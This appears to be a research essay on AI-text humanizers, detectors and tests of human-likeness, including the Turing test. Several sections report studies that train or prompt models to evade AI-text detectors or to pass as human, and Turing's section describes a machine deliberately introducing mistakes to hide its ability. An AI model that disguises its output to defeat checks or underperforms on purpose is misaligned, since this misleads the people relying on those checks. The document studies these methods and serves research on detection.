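Missing facts are a more serious problem. Several of the signs on Wikipedia's list come from having nothing specific to say, and fixing them requires knowing more about the subject. One of Chen's examples replaces a vague sentence about a river's importance to researchers with a statement that the river supports several endemic species, citing a 2019 survey. Neither the species nor the survey appears in the original sentence. A writer who knew the river could add them, but a model that had only the vague sentence would have to look them up or invent them.

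The longest example, a passage about AI coding tools, has the same problem. The first rewrite adds interviews with two engineers who aren't in the original. The model's critique of that draft includes the point that such details can look made up, and the final version drops the names. But the final version still has a first-person narrator who remembers accepting faulty code through inattention, which isn't in the original either. Chen instructs the model to preserve the meaning, but the text sounds more human partly because it includes an experience that nobody reported.

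Vague praise comes from a lack of knowledge, and a rewrite can remove the vagueness without supplying the knowledge. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. If the rewrite replaced the praise with an invented survey, the result would be worse for a Wikipedia editor, because vague praise at least prompts a reader to check.

Humanizer also can't help its users explain editorial choices they didn't make. Tech Brew notes that Wikipedia has only a very short section on signs of human writing, and that one of the best signs is whether the supposed author can explain their editorial choices.

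### The market for humanizers

Chen gives his file away, but other humanizers are sold commercially. Tech Brew describes a growing market that includes Grammarly, QuillBot and Undetectable AI. Some sellers promise to defeat detectors, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) covers these guarantees in an appendix on vendors' marketing. But Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the detector Pangram largely withstood humanizers, while the performance of other detectors varied from case to case.

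The guarantees are useful evidence of motive, because customers might want smoother prose for many reasons, but a promise to evade detection appeals only to those who expect a test. Demand for humanizers also depends on detectors being in use. Tech Brew reports that some colleges spend tens of thousands of dollars a year on detectors. This gives their students a reason to want a humanizer, including students who wrote their own essays and fear a false accusation.

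Some companies sell both AI detectors and tools for disguising AI text, so they can gain whether detection or disguise is ahead. Scribbr, which provides writing services to students, offers an AI detector and an *AI Humanizer* on the same website. It advertises the latter as removing the "telltale signs" of AI text.

Researchers have also built humanizers. In July, *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕* (李, 2026) described a free tool for scientific papers and grant applications, built by Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota. The tool matches an author's style and aims to remove traces of AI without changing the meaning. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, called it unsophisticated. Pangram's detector caught most, but not all, of the AI language in early trials, and the company is preparing a version designed to recognise humanized text.

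Scientists disagreed about whether the tool was acceptable. Miguel Angel Blazquez Rodriguez, a plant biologist in Valencia, called it cheating. He and others worried that it would tempt more researchers to use AI without disclosing it. Misha Teplitskiy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, supported it because many scientists who aren't native English speakers use AI to polish their papers, and more natural prose helps them compete on equal terms. Ding considered the tool a separate matter from misconduct, and said that failing to disclose AI help where a journal requires it is misconduct however the author produced the text.

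The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibits grant applications substantially written by AI, and one researcher had used AI to submit 40 applications at once. Michael Lauer, who oversaw the agency's external grants for many years, said that using a humanizer to evade detection on an application would be very serious misconduct, and that concealment is worse than the original violation. A grant applicant therefore has much more to gain from passing, and much more to lose if caught, than someone writing an email.

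Not everyone who uses the humanizer wants to evade a detector. Francisco Maria Calisto, a health informatics researcher in Lisbon, uses it mainly for emails and code documentation, which few people would check for AI writing. The number of people who use a humanizer is therefore only an upper limit on the number who use it to pass as human.

The descriptions of such tools also don't reliably show why people made them. After the criticism, Ding changed his project's description from removing common traces of AI to improving clarity and tone, and added a reminder about disclosure. The new wording may describe his aims more accurately, or it may just be easier to defend.

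### What developers have changed

The clearest developer response to a known sign of AI writing is OpenAI's change to how ChatGPT handles em dashes. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all of a user's conversations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT had previously ignored such requests. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes Altman calling the change a "small-but-happy win".

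OpenAI kept the dash in ChatGPT's normal style but let users turn it off, so anyone who wanted to avoid this sign of AI writing could do so with almost no effort. Altman presented the change as the chatbot finally following an instruction, which customers want it to do whatever the instruction is. The announcement fits the idea that developers make it easier for users to produce text that imitates human writing, but not the stronger claim that they train models to pass as human.

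OpenAI made other changes to the default style. Its notes on new versions, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, describe the following ones between April 2025 and May 2026:

- In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.
- On 3 March 2026 it reduced needless caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".
- On 16 March it cut back on teasers that promise the user something more, such as sentences beginning "You'll never believe".
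- On 28 May it reduced overlong answers and answers with too many bullet points.

Early that May, OpenAI had also made ChatGPT's default model use fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

Much of this overlaps with the patterns in Humanizer, which include flattery, excessive hedging, offers of further help, bulleted lists and emoji. Anyone judging texts by Wikipedia's list would have found several of its signs becoming less reliable. But OpenAI gives other reasons for the updates. It says the 3 March update directly reflected user feedback about tone and conversational flow, and that the 28 May update made answers easier to read. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o about four months before Wikipedia's editors released their list, so the list can't explain that change.

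OpenAI has sometimes made its products more humanlike for reasons other than passing a test. In June 2025, it gave ChatGPT's voice more realistic pauses and emphasis so that conversations would feel "more fluid and human-like".

OpenAI also publishes a rulebook for its models' behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), whose stated aim is models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. A September 2025 revision added principles and examples for the default personality. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 and dropped most of the style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

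A developer using its rulebook to remove published signs of AI would be more likely to add style rules than to drop them. Changes to the rulebook are only weak evidence about training, because a company can penalise a phrase in training without mentioning it in a public document.

None of these documents shows OpenAI training a model against AI-text detectors, and the release notes don't mention such detectors. That doesn't prove it never happened. The notes cover one company, focus on changes users will notice, and rarely explain how training produced them. A company that had trained against detectors would also have little reason to say so. Still, the stated reasons are enough to explain the changes, and by October 2026 OpenAI was preparing to watermark text in the EU, which makes its output easier to recognise.

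Nous Research comes closer to being a developer that acted on Wikipedia's list, since it trains models as well as making Hermes Agent. The company says the agent's normal style already avoids most of the listed patterns. Its version of Humanizer also includes an instruction for the agent to apply the file to its own release notes and summaries, so a user may get humanized text without asking for it. But the file consists of written instructions that anyone could add to another agent, so it isn't evidence that Nous Research trained a model to avoid the signs.

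A benchmark published in 2026 scores how human an AI agent appears when it operates a phone, which gives some builders of agents a target for behaviour as well as prose.

### Writers who change their own prose

People who write without AI have responded to the same signs. In a first-person account published by McGill University, a writer describes realising, when ChatGPT came out in 2022, that their own prose had the same long sentences and many dashes as its output. At first they took this as a compliment. But after teachers and reviewers began to use detectors, which measure how predictable the wording is and how much the sentences vary, the writer gave up dashes and semicolons and stopped putting sentences of more than 20 words next to each other.

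The writer knew about the resemblance from the start but changed nothing until a test penalized it, so the test, rather than the existence of AI, prompted the change.

Others make mistakes on purpose, as Pal reported in October 2026. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) writes that people reportedly avoid words that supposedly sound machine-like. She treats this as an "oppositional pathway" of language change, in which people move away from how they think machines write. Personal accounts show that some people do this, but not that it is common enough to change written English.

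Other people have come to sound more like AI, often without noticing. Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT's release he realised he was saying "delve" more often, and he set out to check whether others were too. Tom Juzek, a linguist at Florida State University, compared the use of words that chatbots favour with that of their synonyms in spoken language. The favoured words became much more common after ChatGPT's release, while use of the synonyms hardly changed.

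The synonyms make this stronger evidence than a simple count, because if people had just begun to discuss different subjects, words with the same meaning should have become more common too. Speech is also harder than writing to hand over to a chatbot, although a speaker may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote.

### How the human baseline shifts

Signs of AI writing are useful only when compared with how often they appear in human writing. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports on a September 2026 study in which the computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı argues that AI text is changing this baseline. Mıhcı counted words associated with AI, such as "intricate", "showcase" and "underscore", in 18,989 research abstracts from 2019 to 2026, and compared their frequency before and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

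| Field | Before (per 10,000 words) | After (per 10,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| Neuroscience | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The rise in mathematics was too small to distinguish from no change. Mıhcı used mathematics as a control because a general shift in academic English should have affected it too. The control is imperfect because mathematicians may write in a different style or use chatbots less for their abstracts.

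Mıhcı argues that a second AI model can rewrite a first model's draft until the usual signs are gone. A human editor then approves the result, and it is published under a person's name. Later detectors and models, he says, learn from published text as if people had written all of it.

The word counts show that language associated with AI has spread through two fields, but not that anyone rewrote the abstracts to hide it. If anything, a successful rewrite would have lowered the counts by removing these words. Mıhcı also founded HumanizeMy.ai, a humanizer company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that detectors are becoming unreliable.

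One word in the study, "delve", did decline as it might have if writers or toolmakers had reacted to its reputation. It appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.12% of those from 2026, though the 2026 figures are incomplete. Authors or humanizers may have removed it, or newer models may use it less. As with blinking, a comparison with equally common but unpublished signs would help separate these explanations.

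The effect on a test depends on whether AI or human writers change how often they use the sign, and in which direction. Suppose a tester has 1,000 texts, 500 by AI and 500 by people, and flags any that contain a stock phrase found in 60% of AI texts and 5% of human ones. The test flags 300 AI texts and 25 human texts, so a flagged text has a 92% chance of being AI. The following figures show how these results change as either group uses the phrase more or less often.

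| AI texts with the phrase | Human texts with the phrase | How many times as common in AI texts | Chance that a flagged text is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% |
| 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |

When humanizers halve the phrase's frequency in AI texts, its value as evidence falls from 12 to 6. If people also pick up the phrase from chatbots and use it three times as often, its value falls to 2. The two changes multiply, so moderate shifts by both groups weaken the evidence more than either would alone.

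People who avoid the phrase have the opposite effect, as the last row shows. The test then flags only 10 human texts instead of 25, so fewer people are at risk. But the phrase becomes stronger evidence of AI, so anyone who keeps using it is accused with more confidence. A writer who gives up em dashes may therefore make life harder for writers who keep them. The test also catches only 150 of the 500 AI texts, half as many as at first.

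A detector trained on older writing would miss these changes. If it still uses the figures in the first row when those in the third are correct, it will rate a flagged text as 92% likely to be AI when the correct figure is 67%. People would have written one in three of the flagged texts, and they might only have picked up a phrase that they kept reading.

Updating the detector with recent writing creates a different problem, because some of that writing comes from AI. A study described in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers. Suppose AI wrote the same share of a sample labeled as human. If a phrase appeared in 5% of the human texts and 60% of the AI texts, it would appear in about 12.4% of the sample. The tester would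 conclude that people used the phrase more than twice as often as they did, even if human writing had not changed.

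## Whether fitting a known test makes a system pass others

A tester who finds that AI texts no longer contain "delve" can look for another sign, but this works only if other signs remain. If a machine that learns to match people in one respect comes to match them in most respects, fitting it to a published test would make it more like people in general, and changing the criterion would help the tester little. Several research teams have examined this by fitting a system to one test and then giving it a different one.

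### Training models to behave like people

In the most direct experiment, published in May 2026, Rmus and colleagues used 30 tasks to show that process features can separate people from AI agents even when both score equally well. They call their approach the Process Turing Test. They tested 97 people and three commercial agents, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent went through the whole set 50 times, for 150 runs in total. Every task took less than a minute, about as long as a CAPTCHA.

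Two of the tasks were CAPTCHAs. The agents scored as well on them as people did, but clicked the tiles in a different order. Process features distinguished agents from people about equally well whether or not their scores were similar. The AUC was 0.88 on the 13 tasks with similar scores and 0.87 on the 17 tasks with different scores, where scores alone gave 0.80.

Nobody had tried to make these agents pass, so the researchers next tried to do it themselves, as an attacker would. They used three tasks that they could write out as text. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws from four decks of cards, two of them riskier than the others, and learns from wins and losses. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player has to work out a matching rule that changes without warning. In the Information Sampling Task, the player pays to turn over numbered tiles before guessing which of two rows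 has the higher average. The process features include how often a player repeats a choice after a win or switches after a loss, and how many tiles they turn over.

The researchers trained five open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Plain imitation taught a model to predict each choice a person made. A model can do this fairly well and still drift from human behaviour over a whole game, because small errors add up. Feature training therefore also penalised the model when its overall pattern differed from the human average.

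A classifier trained to distinguish people from the three commercial agents and the five original models then scored the results. Its training data included no runs from the trained models. A run passed if the classifier rated it at least 50% likely to be human. In the table, "known features" are those that feature training targeted, and "withheld features" are other features of the same task.

| Model | Known features | Withheld features | Other tasks |
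|---|---|---|---|
| Feature training (average of five models) | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| Plain imitation (average of five models) | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not tested separately |

GPT-5 passed in 7.6% of its runs, and Gemini and Claude never passed. The five original models averaged about 11%.

Feature training beat plain imitation by 24 percentage points on the known features, but by only 5 on the withheld ones and 3 on other tasks. The drop was clearest in the largest model, which after feature training passed 90.5% of the time on the known features, 59% on the withheld ones and 18% on other tasks. It had also passed 18% of the time before any training, but under a classifier that used all three tasks together, so the two 18% figures are only roughly comparable.

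Fitting the known features may have made some models less humanlike in other ways. The 7-billion-parameter model passed the test on withheld features in 22% of runs after feature training, compared with 48% after plain imitation. The 32-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse, while the other three did better. With only five models, these differences could be due to chance.

The pass rate depends on the classifier's threshold, so the researchers also measured how many standard deviations each model's features were from the human average. On the known features, the average distance was 0.22 after feature training and 0.40 after plain imitation. On other tasks, the averages were 0.66 and 0.62, so feature training no longer had an advantage.

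Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human choices from many psychological experiments, did almost equally well on known and withheld features, although its training didn't target any list of features. This suggests that training a model on a wide range of human behaviour makes it resemble people more broadly than fitting it closely to a particular test does. Someone who wanted a model to pass unfamiliar tests would need far more human data than a published test supplies.

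These results count against the idea that fitting a model to one published test makes it imitate people in general, but the experiment was small. The researchers used only three tasks and trained each model on one at a time. An attacker who trained a model on dozens of tasks together might well make it resemble people more broadly. The human data came from a single recruitment site, and other people may behave differently.

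Three of the four authors work for the company Proof of Human, which presumably gains if such tests look hard to beat. That is a reason for caution about the low pass rates on other tasks. It is less reason to doubt the 66%, because that result counts against relying on a fixed set of known features. Even a 20% pass rate would be too high for a website that allowed unlimited attempts.

### Fooling one detector but not another

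Something similar happens when researchers train models to evade AI-text detectors. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained three open-weight models to write Reddit comments that the public detector Fast-DetectGPT would rate as human. They then ran the comments through detectors the training hadn't targeted.

The detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both measure how predictable a text's wording is to a language model. StyleDetect instead compares a new text with samples of AI writing, using a program trained to recognise when two texts have the same author.

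| Detector | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (the target) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.96 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked AI comments as more human than human-written ones. The training worked as well against Binoculars, which it had never used, as against its target detector, because the two measure nearly the same thing. It had almost no effect on StyleDetect. A tester who replaces one detector with another of the same kind may therefore gain nothing.

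StyleDetect had an advantage, because the researchers gave it 100 samples written by the original models. To check whether this explained the result, they gave the same samples to a detector that compared meaning instead of style. Its AUC was only 0.67 before the training and 0.66 after, so the samples alone weren't enough. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that StyleDetect still worked with samples from other models, which matters because a tester rarely knows which model someone used.

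One existing rewriting tool made comments harder for StyleDetect to identify as AI-written but easier for Binoculars. It lowered StyleDetect's AUC from 0.98 to 0.87 and raised Binoculars' AUC from 0.79 to 0.92. The rewritten comments had a less recognisable style but more of the statistical patterns that Binoculars measures.

A system can fool both kinds of detector. The researchers built one that imitated the styles of particular people and was also designed to be hard to detect. It evaded all nine detectors they tried when each had only one text to judge. It took about 5.6 seconds per text, ten times as long as the models trained against Fast-DetectGPT, but that is still a short wait for someone disguising one essay. The likeness was narrow in the first experiment because the training had a narrow target. An attacker who expects several tests can try to pass more than one.

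### Expert readers and their list of clues

Chen's Humanizer tells a model to avoid the signs on Wikipedia's list. In January 2025, more than a year earlier, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested whether a similar approach could fool the people who had supplied the signs to avoid. For their paper, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, they recruited five people who often used AI for writing and editing. These experts received no training and never learned which of their answers were wrong.

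Each of the study's five experiments used 30 nonfiction articles from American publications and 30 AI articles with the same titles and subtitles. In the first, the experts on average caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is close to guessing. They were nearly as confident as the experts.

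For the last experiment, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, and combined the lists into a guidebook. They gave it to OpenAI's o1-pro model and asked for articles that a reader using the guidebook wouldn't recognise as AI-written. The table compares the results with those for o1-pro articles written without the guidebook.

| Judge | Caught without the guidebook | Caught with the guidebook |
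|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars (more sensitive setting) | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, using the guidebook to detect AI | 80% | 3% |

The experts' majority vote caught all 30 articles and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. The last row is the closest match to a published criterion, because the writer and the detector had the same list, and there the detector caught one article in 30. But GPT-4o fell from 57% to 7% even without the guidebook, so sharing the list can't fully explain the result.

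The experts had noticed signs that their lists left out, such as the new articles giving people titles like "Dr." or "Prof." much more often than human writers do. Vocabulary appeared in 42% of their correct explanations, down from 57%, but they also used other clues. One expert looked at how natural the quotations sounded, and another at how the article flowed. A list of signs can therefore be an incomplete record of what a skilled reader uses, and a model that follows the list perfectly may still fail.

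One expert caught none of the 30 articles written with the guidebook. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The guidebook wasn't the main cause, because the expert had caught only five of the 30 articles written without it.

The vote succeeded anyway because each of the other four caught between 87% and 100% of the articles. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of the four would be right about 97% of the time. A perfect score on 30 articles is consistent with that rate, and even with a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

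Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro instructions but didn't retrain it or let it revise articles after the experts had judged them. A toolmaker who could submit drafts repeatedly would have a better chance of passing. The experts were also less confident in the last experiment, choosing the lowest of five confidence ratings for 15% of the articles. The study paid $2 for each reading, so few testers could afford to use this method on a large scale.

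### Why untrained judges were easier to fool

An earlier study had the opposite result. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions written either by real users of professional, dating and home-rental sites or by language models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. In the main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them immediately whether they were right made almost no difference.

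The participants still agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, because many relied on the same clues. They tended to take first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although neither was reliable. They also associated contractions with human writers, but AI descriptions were somewhat more likely to contain them. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although mistakes were more common in the human descriptions. Sinceerly's typos would probably have made these readers more likely to think a text was written by AI.

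Jakesch and colleagues then trained programs to predict which descriptions people would think were written by a human. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but the researchers used them to pick the AI descriptions that the programs rated most likely to seem human. New participants judged these descriptions to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI descriptions and 51.7% for those written by people.

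The selected descriptions matched what the judges expected people to write, which differed from what people actually wrote, so they wouldn't necessarily have passed a better test. For example, more contractions would make a description seem more human to the judges, but a classifier based on the true pattern would count them as slight evidence of AI.

Differences between the two studies could explain their results. An article of several hundred words contains more evidence than a short profile. The experts had also read a lot of AI text, and most of their clues were valid. A majority vote helps when readers make different mistakes, as the experts did. When readers share a false belief, as the untrained judges did about contractions, a vote repeats the mistake and makes the wrong answer look more certain. Anyone who learns of that belief can fool most of the judges at once.

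### Why studies of humanizers disagree

Studies of commercial humanizers seem to contradict each other. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages in six genres through the humanizer StealthGPT. Depending on the genre and the model that wrote the passage, the detector Pangram missed 0–5% of the results, Originality.ai 2–21% and GPTZero 26–77%.

A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested Pangram and GPTZero on AI-written versions of 642 published abstracts. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each, ranging from a rewrite of the abstract to a new one based on the full article. After another humanizer, Undetectable AI, reworked these versions, each detector flagged fewer than 4% of them.

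The lighter rewrites can't account for the difference, although they were harder to detect from the start. Before humanizing, Pangram caught over 97% of the entirely new abstracts, which made up a third of the AI texts. Even if every text it flagged after humanizing was one of these, it caught at most 12% of them. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The abstracts averaged 180 words before humanizing, and in the earlier study Pangram did well on humanized product reviews of about 80 words.

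The choice of cut-off may explain a little of the difference between the two studies' results. For their main results, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off for each detector and genre that best separated human from AI passages in their sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's cut-off was as low as 0.002 for restaurant reviews. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used 0.5 throughout. Pangram gave the humanized versions of recent abstracts an average score of 0.03 to 0.04, so a very low cut-off might have caught many of them. But its best cut-off for novels was almost 1, and it still caught every humanized novel excerpt, so a low cut-off can't explain its success there.

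Genre probably matters more. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages a model wrote from a simple request. When the model imitated a particular author's style after reading five of that author's passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed 24–29% of the imitations in scientific writing and 1–5% in fiction.

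Scientific prose may be hard to judge because its conventions leave less room for personal style. But Epoch AI tested no humanizers and had only 99 imitations in each genre. StealthGPT and Undetectable AI are also different humanizers, and both the humanizers and the detectors changed between the studies. Running both humanizers on the same texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from them.

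The academic study also found that people who make modest use of AI can be more likely to be flagged than those who hide it. The detectors flagged 38–80% of the abstracts that Gemini had only reworked, before any humanizing, depending on the detector and the period. Gemini had been instructed to make the prose sound more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. The detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015 but 9–15% of those from 2023–2025. Some of the recent authors may have used AI, so these flags aren't necessarily wrong.

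A humanized text that gets past a detector may fail a different check. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) examined 363 texts from 11 commercial humanizers. Every tool altered facts or quotations in a large share of the documents, mostly by rewording text inside quotation marks. Changes to numbers and names alone exceeded the researchers' 20% threshold for 10 of the 11 tools. An editor who compared the quotations with their sources could notice the alterations without a detector, although a misquotation doesn't prove that AI was involved.

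### A limit on every detector

A detector may fail because it is badly designed or because AI and human texts no longer differ enough. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how well any possible detector can perform.

Whether a system that fits a known test also passes others depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible yes-or-no tests, between the share of AI texts a test flags and the share of human texts it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of text have exactly the same statistics, and 1 if some test can separate them perfectly.

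By this definition, no test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a test that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The highest curve allowed starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

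AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A TV of 0.2 allows an AUC of at most 0.68, and a TV of 0.5 allows at most 0.875. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55.

This limit also shows why imitating one trait may not be enough. TV accounts for every difference between the texts, so it can't be smaller than the gap in any single trait. If a stock phrase appears in 60% of AI texts and 5% of human ones, TV is at least 0.55. Suppose a humanizer reduces the phrase to 5% of AI texts, but 50% of them still use formal titles for people, compared with 20% of human texts. TV is then still at least 0.3. To bring it close to zero, the humanizer would have to match human writing in every respect, including combinations of traits.

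Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as language models improve, and supported this with simulations and estimates. The change isn't automatic, since Pagan and colleagues found that later training made chatbot replies easier to tell from human ones. The true TV is very hard to measure because it involves every possible text. A detector's success puts a lower bound on TV, but a detector can fail even when TV is large. In the experiment by Rivera Soto and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did poorly, while StyleDetect had an AUC of 0.96 on the same comments.

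### What more text can restore

The limit applies to a single text of a given length, but a tester may have several. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples from the same source. When a tester judges several texts together, the relevant TV is the distance between whole collections, which approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the two kinds of text are identical.

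Suppose a trait appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, and the texts don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2. A tester who flags every text with the trait catches 60% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 40% of the human ones. With 25 texts per account, a tester who flags accounts that show the trait in most of their texts catches 85% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. With 101 texts per account, those rates are about 98% and 2%.

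Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed to reach a given AUC is of the order of

ln(1 / (1 − AUC)) / TV²

For an AUC of 0.99, this gives roughly 115 texts when TV is 0.2 and 460 when it is 0.1. As with repeated CAPTCHA puzzles, halving the gap quadruples the number needed. A long text can replace several short ones, but its sentences share a subject and style, so each adds less evidence than an independent sample would.

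Rivera Soto and colleagues' strongest system evaded every detector on single texts, but they could detect it when they pooled more of its output. Five blog extracts were enough, while its Reddit comments stayed hard to detect in groups of up to about 50. The system had learned from Reddit comments, so it probably imitated them better. The models trained only against Fast-DetectGPT were detectable from five comments.

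Some testers already have this much text. A school may keep a student's earlier essays, and a social media site has each user's past posts. Someone who receives one email from a stranger has only that short text, so the lower limit applies.

The simple calculation for pooling texts also assumes that they all come from the same kind of writer. A student who wrote eight essays and used AI for two more breaks that assumption. A score based on all ten might show that the student sometimes uses AI, but the teacher would still not know which essays AI wrote.

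## Tests that look for human mistakes reward hiding ability

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined an interrogator asking an unseen respondent to add 34957 to 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error or say whether the respondent is a person or a machine, but later in the paper he explains why a machine might answer this way. He considers the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would expose it, and replies that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator.

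A machine that can add correctly does better in a test that looks for human mistakes if it seems unable to add. Suppose a website shows visitors ten digits and asks them to repeat the list. Of every 100 people, 90 get five to eight digits right, five get fewer and five get more. If the site admits everyone who gets at least five right, the owner of a machine has a reason to improve it until it reaches five, and it still passes if it reaches ten. If the site admits only scores from five to eight, a machine that scores ten fails, and its owner can get it through only by making it do worse.

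The upper limit also excludes people with very good memories. Out of 1,000 people, the site would reject 50 for remembering too little and 50 for remembering too much.

A machine also has to make the right kind of mistake. Turing thought a faulty machine would probably give itself away by choosing an unsuitable one. The answer in his example, 105621, is a plausible human slip because a person would get it by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column.

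### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner set up a yearly prize for the program that seemed most human. At the first contest, in Boston in November 1991, ten judges exchanged typed messages with six programs and two people, spending about seven minutes on each. To give the programs a chance, the organisers limited each conversation to one topic and banned "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub won $1,500 with a program that five of the ten judges classed as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could take its nonsense for humour.

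One of the two people, Cynthia Clay, answered questions about Shakespeare. Three judges mistook her for a program, and at least one did so because she knew more than the judge thought a human could.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who had been one of the contest's referees, complained in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that it "rewards cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". He compared it to a yearly prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492. In his example, a man with big springs on his shoes wins the first year, and everyone else builds bigger springs because a year is too short to invent the wing.

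Entrants described the same pressure. Jason Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, wrote that judges could watch messages appear as the programs typed them, so he had to imitate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors to have a chance of winning. Another entrant, Thomas Whalen, had his program play a cleaner who read little and worked nights, which excused it from knowing about books or evening television.

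Loebner defended the prize in *Why a Loebner Prize*, arguing that a guaranteed yearly award left time for long-term work and that weak early winners would encourage better entrants. He wrote that even research on springs could be useful, since Mozart had complained in 1781 about a painful ride in a mail coach. He also wanted somebody to run the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades but never formally tried. In a letter published by Salon (2003), he defended the test as one measure of intelligence.

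Loebner was right that the contest could teach its entrants something. Hutchens, who thought the contest was doomed to fail, said that building his programs taught him a great deal about how language works. But better entrants didn't arrive quickly. The number of programs fell from six to three in the second year, and Weintraub won again. Shieber thought AI researchers stayed away because they realised that trying to win the prize would not advance their field. Two decades later, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), he found a newly celebrated chatbot, Eugene Goostman, using the same tricks as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turned users' statements into questions.

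The prize is good evidence that a test can lead people to build machines that imitate human faults, but weaker evidence about how developers would respond. Entrants included hobbyists and a man who sold his program, while most researchers ignored the contest. The programs that later did much better in Turing tests were general language models, which companies had built for other purposes.

### A persona that beat real people

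In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's arrangement, in which an interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine half the time. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

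Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games when the researchers told it to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, won 56% of its games when it had the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama 38%.

With or without a persona, the instructions made it clear that this was a Turing test by telling the models to convince the interrogator that they were human. The models did much better when they were also told what kind of person to be. The researchers found this persona by trying five sets of instructions on seven models and keeping what worked best. A toolmaker could do the same without training a model.

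Ability alone did little to help a model win. ELIZA won 23% of its games, and GPT-4o without a persona won 21%. Even GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants.

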